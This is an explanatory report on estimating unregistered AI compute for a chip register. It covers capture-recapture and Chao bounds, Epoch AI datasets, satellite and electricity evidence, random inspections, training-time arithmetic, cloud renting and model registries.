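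Timing can distort the comparison too. If 10 of the 30 unregistered clusters opened after the registration deadline, the authority should leave them out, which would lower the estimate from 100 to 67. Results from stable animal populations may also be a poor guide when the number of clusters is growing fast. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) compares taking more samples of an unchanging population with letting the population and the samples grow together, and finds that the statistical properties of the methods can differ dramatically.

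Finally, the estimate covers only clusters that the survey could have found. If another 500 clusters were in disused mines with their own generators, the formula would still give 100.

### Using three or more lists

A third list lets the authority check whether the first two are related. Suppose electricity records reveal 80 clusters, of which 36 are in both the register and the survey, 24 are only in the register, 8 are only in the survey and 12 are in neither. Among these 80 clusters, the odds ratio between the register and the survey is (36 × 12) / (24 × 8) = 2.25.

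If the same ratio holds for clusters that the electricity records missed, about 151 clusters are on none of the three lists. The estimated number of unregistered clusters rises to 193, almost twice the original figure, and the firm floor rises from 30 to 42. However, the authority can't check whether the ratio holds for clusters it hasn't seen. The same problem arises when researchers use overlaps between lists to estimate disease prevalence and numbers of crime victims, two uses described in *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024).

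The statistician Anne Chao published a more cautious approach in 1987. Her formula gives a lower bound even if some clusters are much harder to find than others. If f₁ clusters appear on exactly one of t lists and f₂ appear on exactly two, then

clusters on no list ≥ ((t − 1) / t) × f₁² / (2f₂).

When all clusters are equally easy to find, the two sides are about equal. If some are harder to find, more clusters are on neither list, so the true number is higher than the estimate.

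Suppose three surveys find 300 clusters between them, with 200 in exactly one survey, 80 in two and 20 in all three. The formula gives at least (2/3) × 200² / 160 = 167 clusters that all three surveys missed, for a total of at least 467. If 400 clusters are registered, at least 67 are unregistered. Because the register isn't one of the three surveys, it doesn't matter whether registered clusters are easier to find.

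The bound holds only if the population stays the same and officials match entries correctly. Finding a cluster in one survey also must not change its chance of appearing in another, so the team reading permits must not pass addresses to the team studying satellite images.

The surveys also need to be about equally thorough. If the authority applied Chao's formula to the original register and survey, it would estimate that 200 clusters are on neither list, instead of 70, because the register is much more complete than the survey. The result would no longer be a valid lower bound.

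Even when all the conditions hold, the bound is correct only on average. With the counts above, the figure of 167 has a 95 percent margin of error of about 64 in either direction from chance alone. At the low end of that range, the minimum number of unregistered clusters drops from 67 to 3.

### Epoch AI's clusters and data centres

Epoch AI has published two lists that an authority might use for comparison. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) describes the older one, a dataset of about 500 clusters. Pilz and colleagues estimate that it covered 10 to 20 percent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity in March 2025. But it included about half of the systems used for the 25 largest known training runs, so its coverage evidently depended on how much attention a system had received.

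That dataset would be a poor choice for comparison with a voluntary register. It draws partly on the TOP500 and MLPerf, a set of standard speed tests for AI hardware that companies also enter voluntarily. Owners who like to volunteer information would be on both lists, which would make the estimate of unregistered clusters too low.

The dataset also includes only clusters with at least 1 percent of the performance of the largest one at the time. The largest in March 2025 was xAI's Colossus, with 200,000 chips, so the cut-off was about 2,000 H100-equivalents. A registered cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents could not have appeared in the dataset. The public version leaves out the names of clusters in China and rounds their specifications, so outsiders could not reliably match them to a register. Epoch AI has since retired the dataset and directs users to its newer list of data centres.

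The newer list covers more of the world's compute, though estimates of its coverage vary widely. Koopmanschap and Barten put it at 15 percent of the 20.2 million total discussed earlier. Epoch AI estimated 46 percent on 3 December 2026, with a 90 percent interval from 30 to 79 percent. Epoch AI's estimate implies that the world has 2.2 times as much AI compute as the list covers, or between 1.3 and 3.3 times as much across the interval.

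Epoch AI derives the 46 percent from its estimates of chip sales, so the figure is subject to the same errors as the subtraction method. It could still help an authority check whether the list is independent of the register. If the list included 46 percent of registered compute, it would also include 46 percent of unregistered compute. If it included 70 percent of registered compute, it would include less than 46 percent of unregistered compute, and the simple overlap estimate would be too low.

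The authority would also have to allow for how Epoch AI finds data centres. Its researchers start with company announcements, news, social media posts and other databases. Most of the sites on its list are in the United States, and nearly all began operating in 2024 or later or are still under construction. Registered clusters that opened before 2024 would have little chance of being on the list, so the authority should leave them out of the comparison.

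The researchers found some data centres by accident. While searching for one of Meta's sites in Ohio, they came across Amazon and Microsoft data centres nearby. An obscure cluster is therefore more likely to be listed if it is near a famous one.

### What satellite images show

AI data centres produce so much heat that most need large cooling units on the roof or beside the building. Epoch AI looks for these units, along with rows of backup generators and a nearby substation. A large building with only lorries and loading bays around it is probably a warehouse, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*.

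Smaller clusters are harder to recognise. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100-equivalents would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres but would need cooling towers or large chillers. Such a building would be unusual, because only 3 percent of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. A cluster of 1,000 could use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or supermarket. A cluster of 100 would fit in a 12-metre container with an ordinary air-conditioning unit.

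The main public test of automatic detection comes from Joshua Clymer, who in 2025 built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. Koopmanschap and Barten report that the program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Koopmanschap and Barten do not give the number of sites tested above 10 megawatts, so the perfect score is hard to interpret. Ten successes out of ten, for example, would be consistent with a true detection rate as low as 74 percent. Four misses out of four are also inconclusive, since the program could still find up to about half of small sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also caution that their conclusions about detectable sizes assume nobody is trying to hide the site.

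If satellite surveys can't find clusters below 10 megawatts, the authority should remove clusters of that size from the register before comparing the lists. Leaving them in would mean assuming that owners of small clusters register as readily as owners of large ones.

Researchers can still miss large data centres. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious external cooling, but Epoch AI notes that it can house tens of thousands of chips. Researchers can also misread the equipment they do see. Epoch AI's model initially gave 1.5 gigawatts for a Microsoft building in Wisconsin, which was implausible for its size, because the researchers had mistaken air-cooled condensers for cooling towers. Epoch AI now estimates that its figures for IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

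Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in 2024 that satellite images are of limited use for tracking compute, because they don't show how many chips are inside a building or what type they are. The Federation of American Scientists accepts this limitation but considers the images useful for checking construction and roughly estimating capacity. In its case studies of data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, company announcements didn't always match the activity on the ground. An authority could therefore use images to confirm that a cluster's building exists, then visit it to count the chips.

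### Electricity records and permits

A data centre uses roughly the same amount of electricity day and night, whereas most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility could search its records for steady use, but it would also find cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills and chemical plants, which run around the clock too. The US Energy Information Administration has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts, an average of 75 megawatts each, which is more than enough for a large AI cluster.

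Koopmanschap and Barten say that a cluster drawing 100 kilowatts, enough for about 100 H100-equivalents, would blend in with millions of American businesses. Owners of larger clusters can avoid utility records by generating their own electricity.

Another source is the air-quality permits that data centres normally need for their diesel backup generators. The applications can include floor plans, the number of buildings and the owner's name. The generators often have enough capacity to run the whole site, so their total output is a rough guide to its size. But local governments differ in what they publish, and some of the largest AI data centres have much less backup power than they need at full load.

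Permits and electricity records may also not show whether a data centre contains AI chips. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (2026) uses a statistical model to look for signs of AI use, including power capacity, cooling and equipment density. The results indicate which sites deserve attention but do not classify them definitively, and the paper does not assume that a site without public evidence of AI is used for something else. An authority should be equally careful before adding a suspicious building to its firm floor.

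Koopmanschap and Barten describe satellite images and electricity records as independent sources. That may be true for any particular building, but small clusters are hard to find with either method. Across clusters of all sizes, a cluster found by one method is therefore more likely to be found by the other, and an estimate based on the overlap between the two lists will tend to be too low.

These difficulties help explain why *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* favours tracking chips through the supply chain over searching for secret data centres. It also predicts that developers will increasingly be able to train a model across many data centres, which would make the size of any one site less important.

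### From clusters to compute

So far the overlap method has counted clusters, but the authority wants to know how much compute is missing. Clusters vary too much in size for the authority to multiply the number of missing clusters by an average size. Epoch AI's list has 96 data centres with a total of 15.1 gigawatts of IT power. The five largest have 26 percent of that capacity, and sites range from under 50 megawatts to more than 1,000.

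The authority should instead divide clusters into size classes and compare the lists within each class. The table splits the original 400 registered clusters and the 150 clusters found in the survey into three classes, with sizes in H100-equivalents. The assumption is that registered and unregistered clusters in the same class have the same average size.

| Size class | Registered | Found, registered | Found, unregistered | Estimated unregistered | Average size | Unregistered compute |
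|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10,000 | 60 | 48 | 4 | 5 | 20,000 | 100,000 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 140 | 56 | 14 | 35 | 3,000 | 105,000 |
| 100–1,000 | 200 | 16 | 12 | 150 | 300 | 45,000 |
| Total | 400 | 120 | 30 | 190 | | 250,000 |

The estimated number of unregistered clusters rises from 100 to 190. In this example, large clusters are more likely both to register and to appear in the survey, and combining the classes hid this relationship.

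The average registered cluster has 4,200 H100-equivalents. Multiplying this by 190 would give about 800,000 H100-equivalents, more than three times the estimate in the table, because most of the unregistered clusters are small.

The estimate for the smallest class is imprecise because it rests on only 16 matches. The true number could easily be 100 clusters higher or lower, but this would change the total by only 30,000 H100-equivalents, whereas two more clusters in the largest class would add 40,000. The authority should therefore put most of its effort into finding and measuring large clusters.

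A firm lower bound should count only the 30 clusters that the survey found and assign any unmeasured cluster the smallest size in its class. That comes to 55,200 H100-equivalents, less than a quarter of the estimate.

Converting electrical capacity to compute introduces more error. Amazon's New Carlisle data centre in Indiana has 1,037 megawatts of IT power and 818,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI. Colossus 2 in Memphis has less power (946 megawatts) but more compute (1.112 million H100-equivalents). The authority would need to know which chips a site uses, or assume the least efficient plausible type when calculating a floor.

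### Cartels and modern slavery

Researchers have applied similar methods to illegal activities. In 2014 the economist Peter Ormosi used capture-recapture to study cartels, which are groups of companies that secretly agree to fix prices or divide markets. He estimated that authorities discover less than a fifth of the companies involved. His method allowed for differences between companies and for discovery rates that change over time.

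This approach can misestimate the number of undiscovered offenders because catching a company can change its chance of being caught again. If the company becomes more careful, investigators will catch it less often, and the estimate will be too high. If investigators watch it more closely, they may catch it more often, and the estimate will be too low. Inspecting chip owners could have similar effects.

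In the same year, the British government published an estimate of modern slavery. Bernard Silverman, the Home Office's chief scientific adviser, started with 2,744 potential victims who appeared on lists from sources such as the police, charities and local authorities. He used the overlaps between the lists to estimate that the country had 10,000 to 13,000 potential victims in 2013, about four times as many as were on the lists.

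Whitehead and colleagues later argued that the estimate was unreliable. The lists were almost certainly not independent. A charity that refers someone to the police adds an overlap, which lowers the estimate. If the charity cares for the person and nobody else gets involved, the overlap is smaller and the estimate rises. Most people appeared on only one list, so the estimate also depended heavily on a small number of overlaps.

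Nobody has a true count of cartels or slavery victims to test these estimates against. Estimates for chips are easier to check, because production records give at least a rough limit on how many could be missing. An authority should be suspicious if its overlap estimate implies more compute than chip makers have sold.

### Inspecting sites at random

Random inspections can put an upper bound on unregistered compute, which overlapping lists can't do reliably. The authority first needs a list of every site that could house a cluster, such as every building with an electrical connection above 100 kilowatts. It then picks sites at random and searches them without warning.

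Suppose the authority searches 10 percent of the sites and finds no unregistered clusters. Like a clean audit of the register, this result limits how many there could be. If there were 29, the chance of missing them all would be just under 5 percent (0.9^29), so the authority can be 95 percent confident that there are at most 28.

Searching the largest sites more often gives a tighter bound on compute. The table assumes that inspectors find nothing unregistered and that a site can house at most 1,000 H100-equivalents per megawatt.

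| Electrical connection | Possible sites | Sites searched | Unregistered clusters at most | Unregistered compute at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 MW | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 |
| 1–10 MW | 2,000 | 1,000 | 4 | 40,000 |
| 0.1–1 MW | 20,000 | 2,000 | 28 | 28,000 |

The upper bound is 68,000 H100-equivalents. The confidence that both sampled classes are within their limits is at least 90 percent, rather than 95, because either sample could be unrepresentative by chance. If the clusters had about as much compute per megawatt as OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, the bound would be about 84,000.

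If inspectors find unregistered clusters, the upper limit rises quickly. Finding 14 in the smallest class would suggest 140 in total, and the upper limit would be about 220 clusters with up to 220,000 H100-equivalents.

The bound also depends on inspectors recognising unregistered clusters when they visit them. If they overlook half, the limits in the bottom two rows rise to 10 and 58 clusters. More importantly, the authority could no longer rule out four hidden clusters above 10 megawatts, even though inspectors visited every site of that size. Since these sites have no fixed maximum size, missing a few clusters could leave hundreds of thousands of H100-equivalents undetected. Inspectors therefore need to search large data centres thoroughly, including the parts that operators say contain no AI chips.

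Random visits also improve the overlap method, because the authority chooses sites regardless of whether they are registered. If inspectors visit the same share of sites in every size class and find 40 clusters, 32 of them registered, the estimated uptake rate is 80 percent by number of clusters. With 400 clusters on the register, about 100 would be unregistered. This matches the first example, but the estimate no longer depends on unregistered owners being as visible as registered ones.

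Neither the upper bound nor the uptake rate covers places missing from the authority's list of possible sites. Military bases might be exempt, and a cluster with its own power plant might not have a grid connection to list. An owner determined to hide a large cluster has good reason to choose one of these places.

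## From unregistered chips to unregistered training and deployment

If an authority shows that at least 50,000 H100-equivalents are missing from its register, it still doesn't know whether anyone is training or running a model on them. The 50,000 is a lower bound on the owners' computing capacity, and all of those chips might be idle.

Even companies with nothing to hide have many chips that do no AI work. Epoch AI estimates that 69 percent of Google's AI compute and 74 percent of Meta's was running at the end of 2025. The rest was in storage, in transit or awaiting installation. These shares are rough because they depend on an assumed delay of six weeks to six months between sale and operation. Meta also used about half of its running chips for systems that recommend posts and advertisements, so only about 39 percent of the compute it owned was available to its AI laboratory, Meta Superintelligence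 Labs.

If the unregistered owners resembled Meta, about 19,000 of the 50,000 H100-equivalents would be used for advanced AI. But someone who conceals a cluster probably has a use for it, so the share could be much higher. An upper bound on unregistered chips is more informative, since it also bounds how much work their owners can do with them.

### How long a training run takes

The time a training run needs is

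training time = FLOP required / (chips × rate × utilisation),

where the rate is each chip's rated speed and utilisation is the fraction of that speed that goes into useful work. At full speed, 1,000 H100-equivalents perform 10^18 operations per second, which gives the 12 days mentioned earlier for 10^24 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, they take about 29 days.

Larger runs need far more chips. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI had trained its Grok 4 model with about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, 100,000 H100-equivalents would take about 145 days to perform that much computation. The table gives times for other combinations at the same utilisation.

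| H100-equivalents | 10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 5 × 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 29 days | 289 days | 8 years | 40 years |
| 10,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 289 days | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 14 hours | 6 days | 58 days | 289 days |
| 100,000 | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 145 days |

The table assumes all the chips can work on the same run. If the 50,000 unregistered H100-equivalents belong to 50 unconnected owners with 1,000 each, the first row applies to each owner.

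Utilisation is hard to know from outside. Baker and colleagues report that it ranges from below 1 percent to around 90 percent, depending on the work, hardware and software, and that developers commonly achieve about 50 percent in training. The chips' speed is uncertain too, because an H100 is about twice as fast on 8-bit numbers as on the 16-bit numbers assumed here. A developer who could train entirely in 8-bit arithmetic at the same utilisation would finish the Grok 4-sized run in about 73 days. An authority estimating how soon a hidden cluster could break a rule should therefore assume the higher speed.

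The formula also helps to test proposed limits. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues bans training above 10^24 FLOP and requires approval for runs above 10^22. At 40 percent utilisation, the largest exempt set, 16 H100-equivalents, would need about five years to reach the ban but only 18 days to reach the approval threshold. The exemption is therefore fairly safe for the ban but makes the approval rule difficult to enforce.

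Better algorithms shorten all of these times. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP, or four times their proposed limit. A cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents would need 116 days to do this. If the operations needed for a given level of capability kept falling threefold a year, training an equally capable model would take 39 days one year later and 13 days two years later. After about 15 months, it would no longer exceed the limit.

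A fixed FLOP threshold therefore catches fewer of the models with a given ability. The draft treaty restricts research on algorithms partly for this reason. Baker and colleagues doubt that any agreement could hold capabilities below a fixed level forever, and see verification mainly as a way to understand the newest systems and prepare defences before those systems spread.

### Undeclared work on registered chips

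Checking registered clusters for undeclared work is a separate problem from finding hidden clusters. Baker and colleagues propose comparing the hours registered chips were active with the hours the declared work should have taken.

Meters on the servers could supply the first number. The second is

chip-hours accounted for = declared FLOP / (FLOP per chip-hour at full speed × utilisation).

Suppose a registered cluster of 10,000 H100-equivalents runs for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and its owner declares one training run of 10^25 FLOP. At 40 percent utilisation, that run takes 6.9 million chip-hours, which accounts for almost all of the cluster's time. But if the owner achieved 50 percent, the run took only 5.6 million. The remaining 1.6 million chip-hours would be enough for another 3 × 10^24 FLOP, three times the limit in the draft treaty.

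The authority could protect itself by assuming 50 percent for everyone. An honest owner who achieved only 40 percent would then seem to have more than a million unexplained chip-hours. Baker and colleagues suggest helping such owners make their software more efficient, perhaps with compensation, so that they do reach 50 percent. They also suggest checking whether the chips' power use over time matches the declared work, although an owner might be able to imitate the expected pattern.

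The authority could also estimate the number of operations from power use. However, developers often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so the chips can perform more operations than the developer declares. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* gives the example of a declared run of 10^25 FLOP for which the chips perform 1.5 × 10^25. If the authority allows every owner an extra 50%, an owner who repeats nothing could use it for 5 × 10^24 FLOP of undeclared work.

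All of these methods also need proof that the declared work took place. Baker and colleagues propose using trusted computers to re-run random segments of the work and compare the results. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes special processors that would produce a receipt for each workload. The receipts would have to add up to the data centre's full capacity, and the processors could also confirm that a chip had been idle or offline.

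When a register is large, even a small share of unaccounted chip-hours can be significant compared with the chips missing from it. If owners have registered 450,000 H100-equivalents and can account for 95 percent of the chip-hours, the remaining 5 percent equals 22,500 H100-equivalents running full time, or nearly half the 50,000 missing from the register. Baker and colleagues point out that several small violations could add up to a large one, and suggest setting the limit for each check below the overall limit.

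### The owner may not be the user

A complete register of chip owners would leave out some of the most important developers. According to Epoch AI, other companies own virtually all the chips that OpenAI and Anthropic use.

| Developer | Compute used at the end of 2025 (H100-equivalents) | 90 percent interval | Main owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
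| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.64 million | 0.59–0.79 million | SpaceX |

The company using the chips can also change without any change to the register. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent the whole of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 280,000 H100-equivalents. The chips stayed where they were and SpaceX still owned them, but Anthropic could now train models on them.

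*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that auditors check how much computing each cloud customer receives. The cloud provider would multiply the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time they were active. If it hadn't measured utilisation, it could take the chip-hours from the customer's bill and assume a standard value. Whether a customer appeared to cross the EU's notification threshold of 10^25 FLOP could then depend on the value assumed. For example, 8 million H100-hours would come to about 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP at 40 percent utilisation, but only 0.9 × 10^25 at 30 percent.

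Because the audits are intrusive, the proposal suggests they could be limited to heavy users in places with a high risk of misuse. A customer can also split its work among several providers, so an authority would need to combine the providers' records.

### Deployment has no finishing line

A training run ends after a certain number of operations, but a company can keep deploying a model for as long as it has chips and electricity. The useful measure for deployment is therefore how much the chips can produce in a day.

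Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. Each token takes roughly two floating-point operations (FLOP) for every parameter the model uses, so a model that uses 100 billion parameters needs about 2 × 10^11 FLOP per token. At 10 percent utilisation, one H100-equivalent could produce 500 tokens a second, and 1,000 of them could produce 43 billion tokens a day.

If each user needs 20,000 tokens a day, those 1,000 H100-equivalents could serve about 2 million people. With a model five times as large, they could serve about 430,000. With the smaller model, they could instead support about 22,000 software agents that each need 2 million tokens a day. Limited memory could reduce all of these numbers, and so could a need for quick answers, because chips work more efficiently when they process many requests together.

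An outsider can estimate how many chips a public service needs from its number of users. A secret deployment may have no users to count, so only the number of chips limits how large it could be. Baker and colleagues give disinformation and cyber attacks as examples of large deployments that an authority would miss if it checked only public products.

Epoch AI's estimates in the table above combine research, training and serving, and the evidence for how each developer divides its compute among them is uneven. OpenAI spent about half of its 2025 compute budget on research and development, which Epoch AI converts to about 900,000 H100-equivalents. Anthropic spent more than half of its budget on research and training. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training at Google DeepMind took about 40 percent of all Google's compute. Epoch AI notes that this estimate is difficult to reconcile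 with Google's statement that its cloud business used about half.

Research and development also includes much more than training the models a company releases. At 40 percent utilisation, 900,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run the size of Grok 4's in 16 days. Unless OpenAI trains many models of that size, most of its research compute probably goes to experiments and other work that would not appear in a list of finished models.

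Even the total for serving depends on what the authority counts. Microsoft also runs OpenAI's models for its own customers, on chips that Epoch AI leaves out of OpenAI's total. Including those chips could raise that total by as much as a quarter. An authority that asked OpenAI how much compute it used to serve its models might therefore get an honest answer that was too low.

The five developers together used about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or 30 percent of the 20.2 million produced by the end of 2025. The rest were used for other purposes or were not yet running. Unregistered chips are unlikely to be a random sample of the world's chips, but if they were, most would not be used by the leading developers. The authority would need evidence about particular clusters to say more.

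### Counting models instead of chips

An authority could also apply the subtraction method to models. It would start with the number of models above a training threshold, subtract those that are exempt or that developers have reported, and investigate the rest. The EU's notification rule makes this possible in principle, although the European Commission does not seem to have published the number of notifications.

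*Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts how many released models will have used more than 10^25 FLOP. It projects the total compute available for AI, assumes that 40 percent of it will train released models in 2025 and 2026, and divides that among models of different sizes according to the pattern from 2017 to 2023. The 40 percent share is uncertain; in another model the paper cites, the share for training is 90 percent in 2024.

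| End of year | Median forecast above 10^25 FLOP | 90 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 | 32–64 |
| 2026 | 77 | 51–119 |
| 2027 | 117 | 76–201 |
| 2028 | 165 | 103–306 |

When Kumar and Manning applied their method to 2020–2023, the actual numbers all fell within its 90 percent intervals. For later years, the medians are more likely to be too low than too high, because the historical data come from a list of notable models. That list can miss obscure models, especially those much smaller than the largest of their time. A model trained with 10^25 FLOP was close to the largest in 2023, but that is only a fiftieth of the compute estimated for Grok 4.

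If developers have notified the Commission of 40 models by the end of 2026, the median forecast implies that 37 are missing, and the interval implies 11 to 79. But some models in the forecast may be exempt. Kumar and Manning note that the EU would not regulate models available only elsewhere, such as in China, and that the rules may not cover image generators or models released before August 2025. About 30 models had passed the threshold by April 2025. If all of those were exempt, the low end of the forecast would leave only 21 models for developers to report, and there would be no shortfall.

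A list of named models would provide better evidence than a forecast. If researchers identified a model that was available in the EU, was clearly trained with more than 10^25 FLOP and had no exemption, the authority could ask its developer why it had not notified it of the model. The developer might be late, or its own estimate of the training compute might be just below the threshold.

A real shortfall in models would also be weak evidence about the number of unregistered chips. The developers could have trained all 37 models on registered clusters. Even if they had used unregistered ones, 50,000 H100-equivalents running at 40 percent utilisation could complete 37 runs of 10^25 FLOP in only seven months. The world's stock could do the same work in about 13 hours.

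A full set of notifications would not rule out secret training either. Kumar and Manning count only released models, so a model that a company or government trained and kept to itself would be missing from both counts in the subtraction.

The forecast is rising because developers have more compute and are training many more models above 10^25 FLOP. This is consistent with the earlier point about algorithms, since better algorithms make models below the threshold more capable. Kumar and Manning also consider a threshold that moves with the largest model. They expect 14 to 16 new models a year to come within a factor of ten of that model's training compute. An authority could manage this number more easily, but it would set the threshold too low if the largest model were secret.

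### A register of models

*AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024), which predates most of the recent proposals for registering chips, proposes that governments register advanced models. Developers would have to report a model before deploying it to the public and confirm or update the entry twice a year. Each entry would give the model's size, its training data and compute, general information about the hardware, and the results of any tests. Governments would fine companies that failed to register, and businesses would have to check that any advanced model they used was registered.

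The duty to check would give customers a reason to avoid unregistered models, wherever the developer had trained them. It could work well against a company that wants to sell its model, but would do little against a government or company that wants to use a model in secret and so has no customers to lose. The duty to register also starts only at deployment, so a developer could train a dangerous model and experiment with it without appearing on the register.

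A register of models could still help an authority find missing chips, because the declared training compute implies a minimum number of them. Suppose a developer registers a model that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP and shows that training lasted 180 days. At 50 percent utilisation, the training run needed about 64,000 H100-equivalents. If chip registers and cloud records account for only 30,000, at least 34,000 are missing.

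That floor depends heavily on the assumed speed. If the developer could have trained in 8-bit arithmetic, it might have needed only 32,000 H100-equivalents, so about 2,000 would be missing. At 60 percent utilisation, it would have needed fewer than 30,000, and the authority could not show that any were missing.
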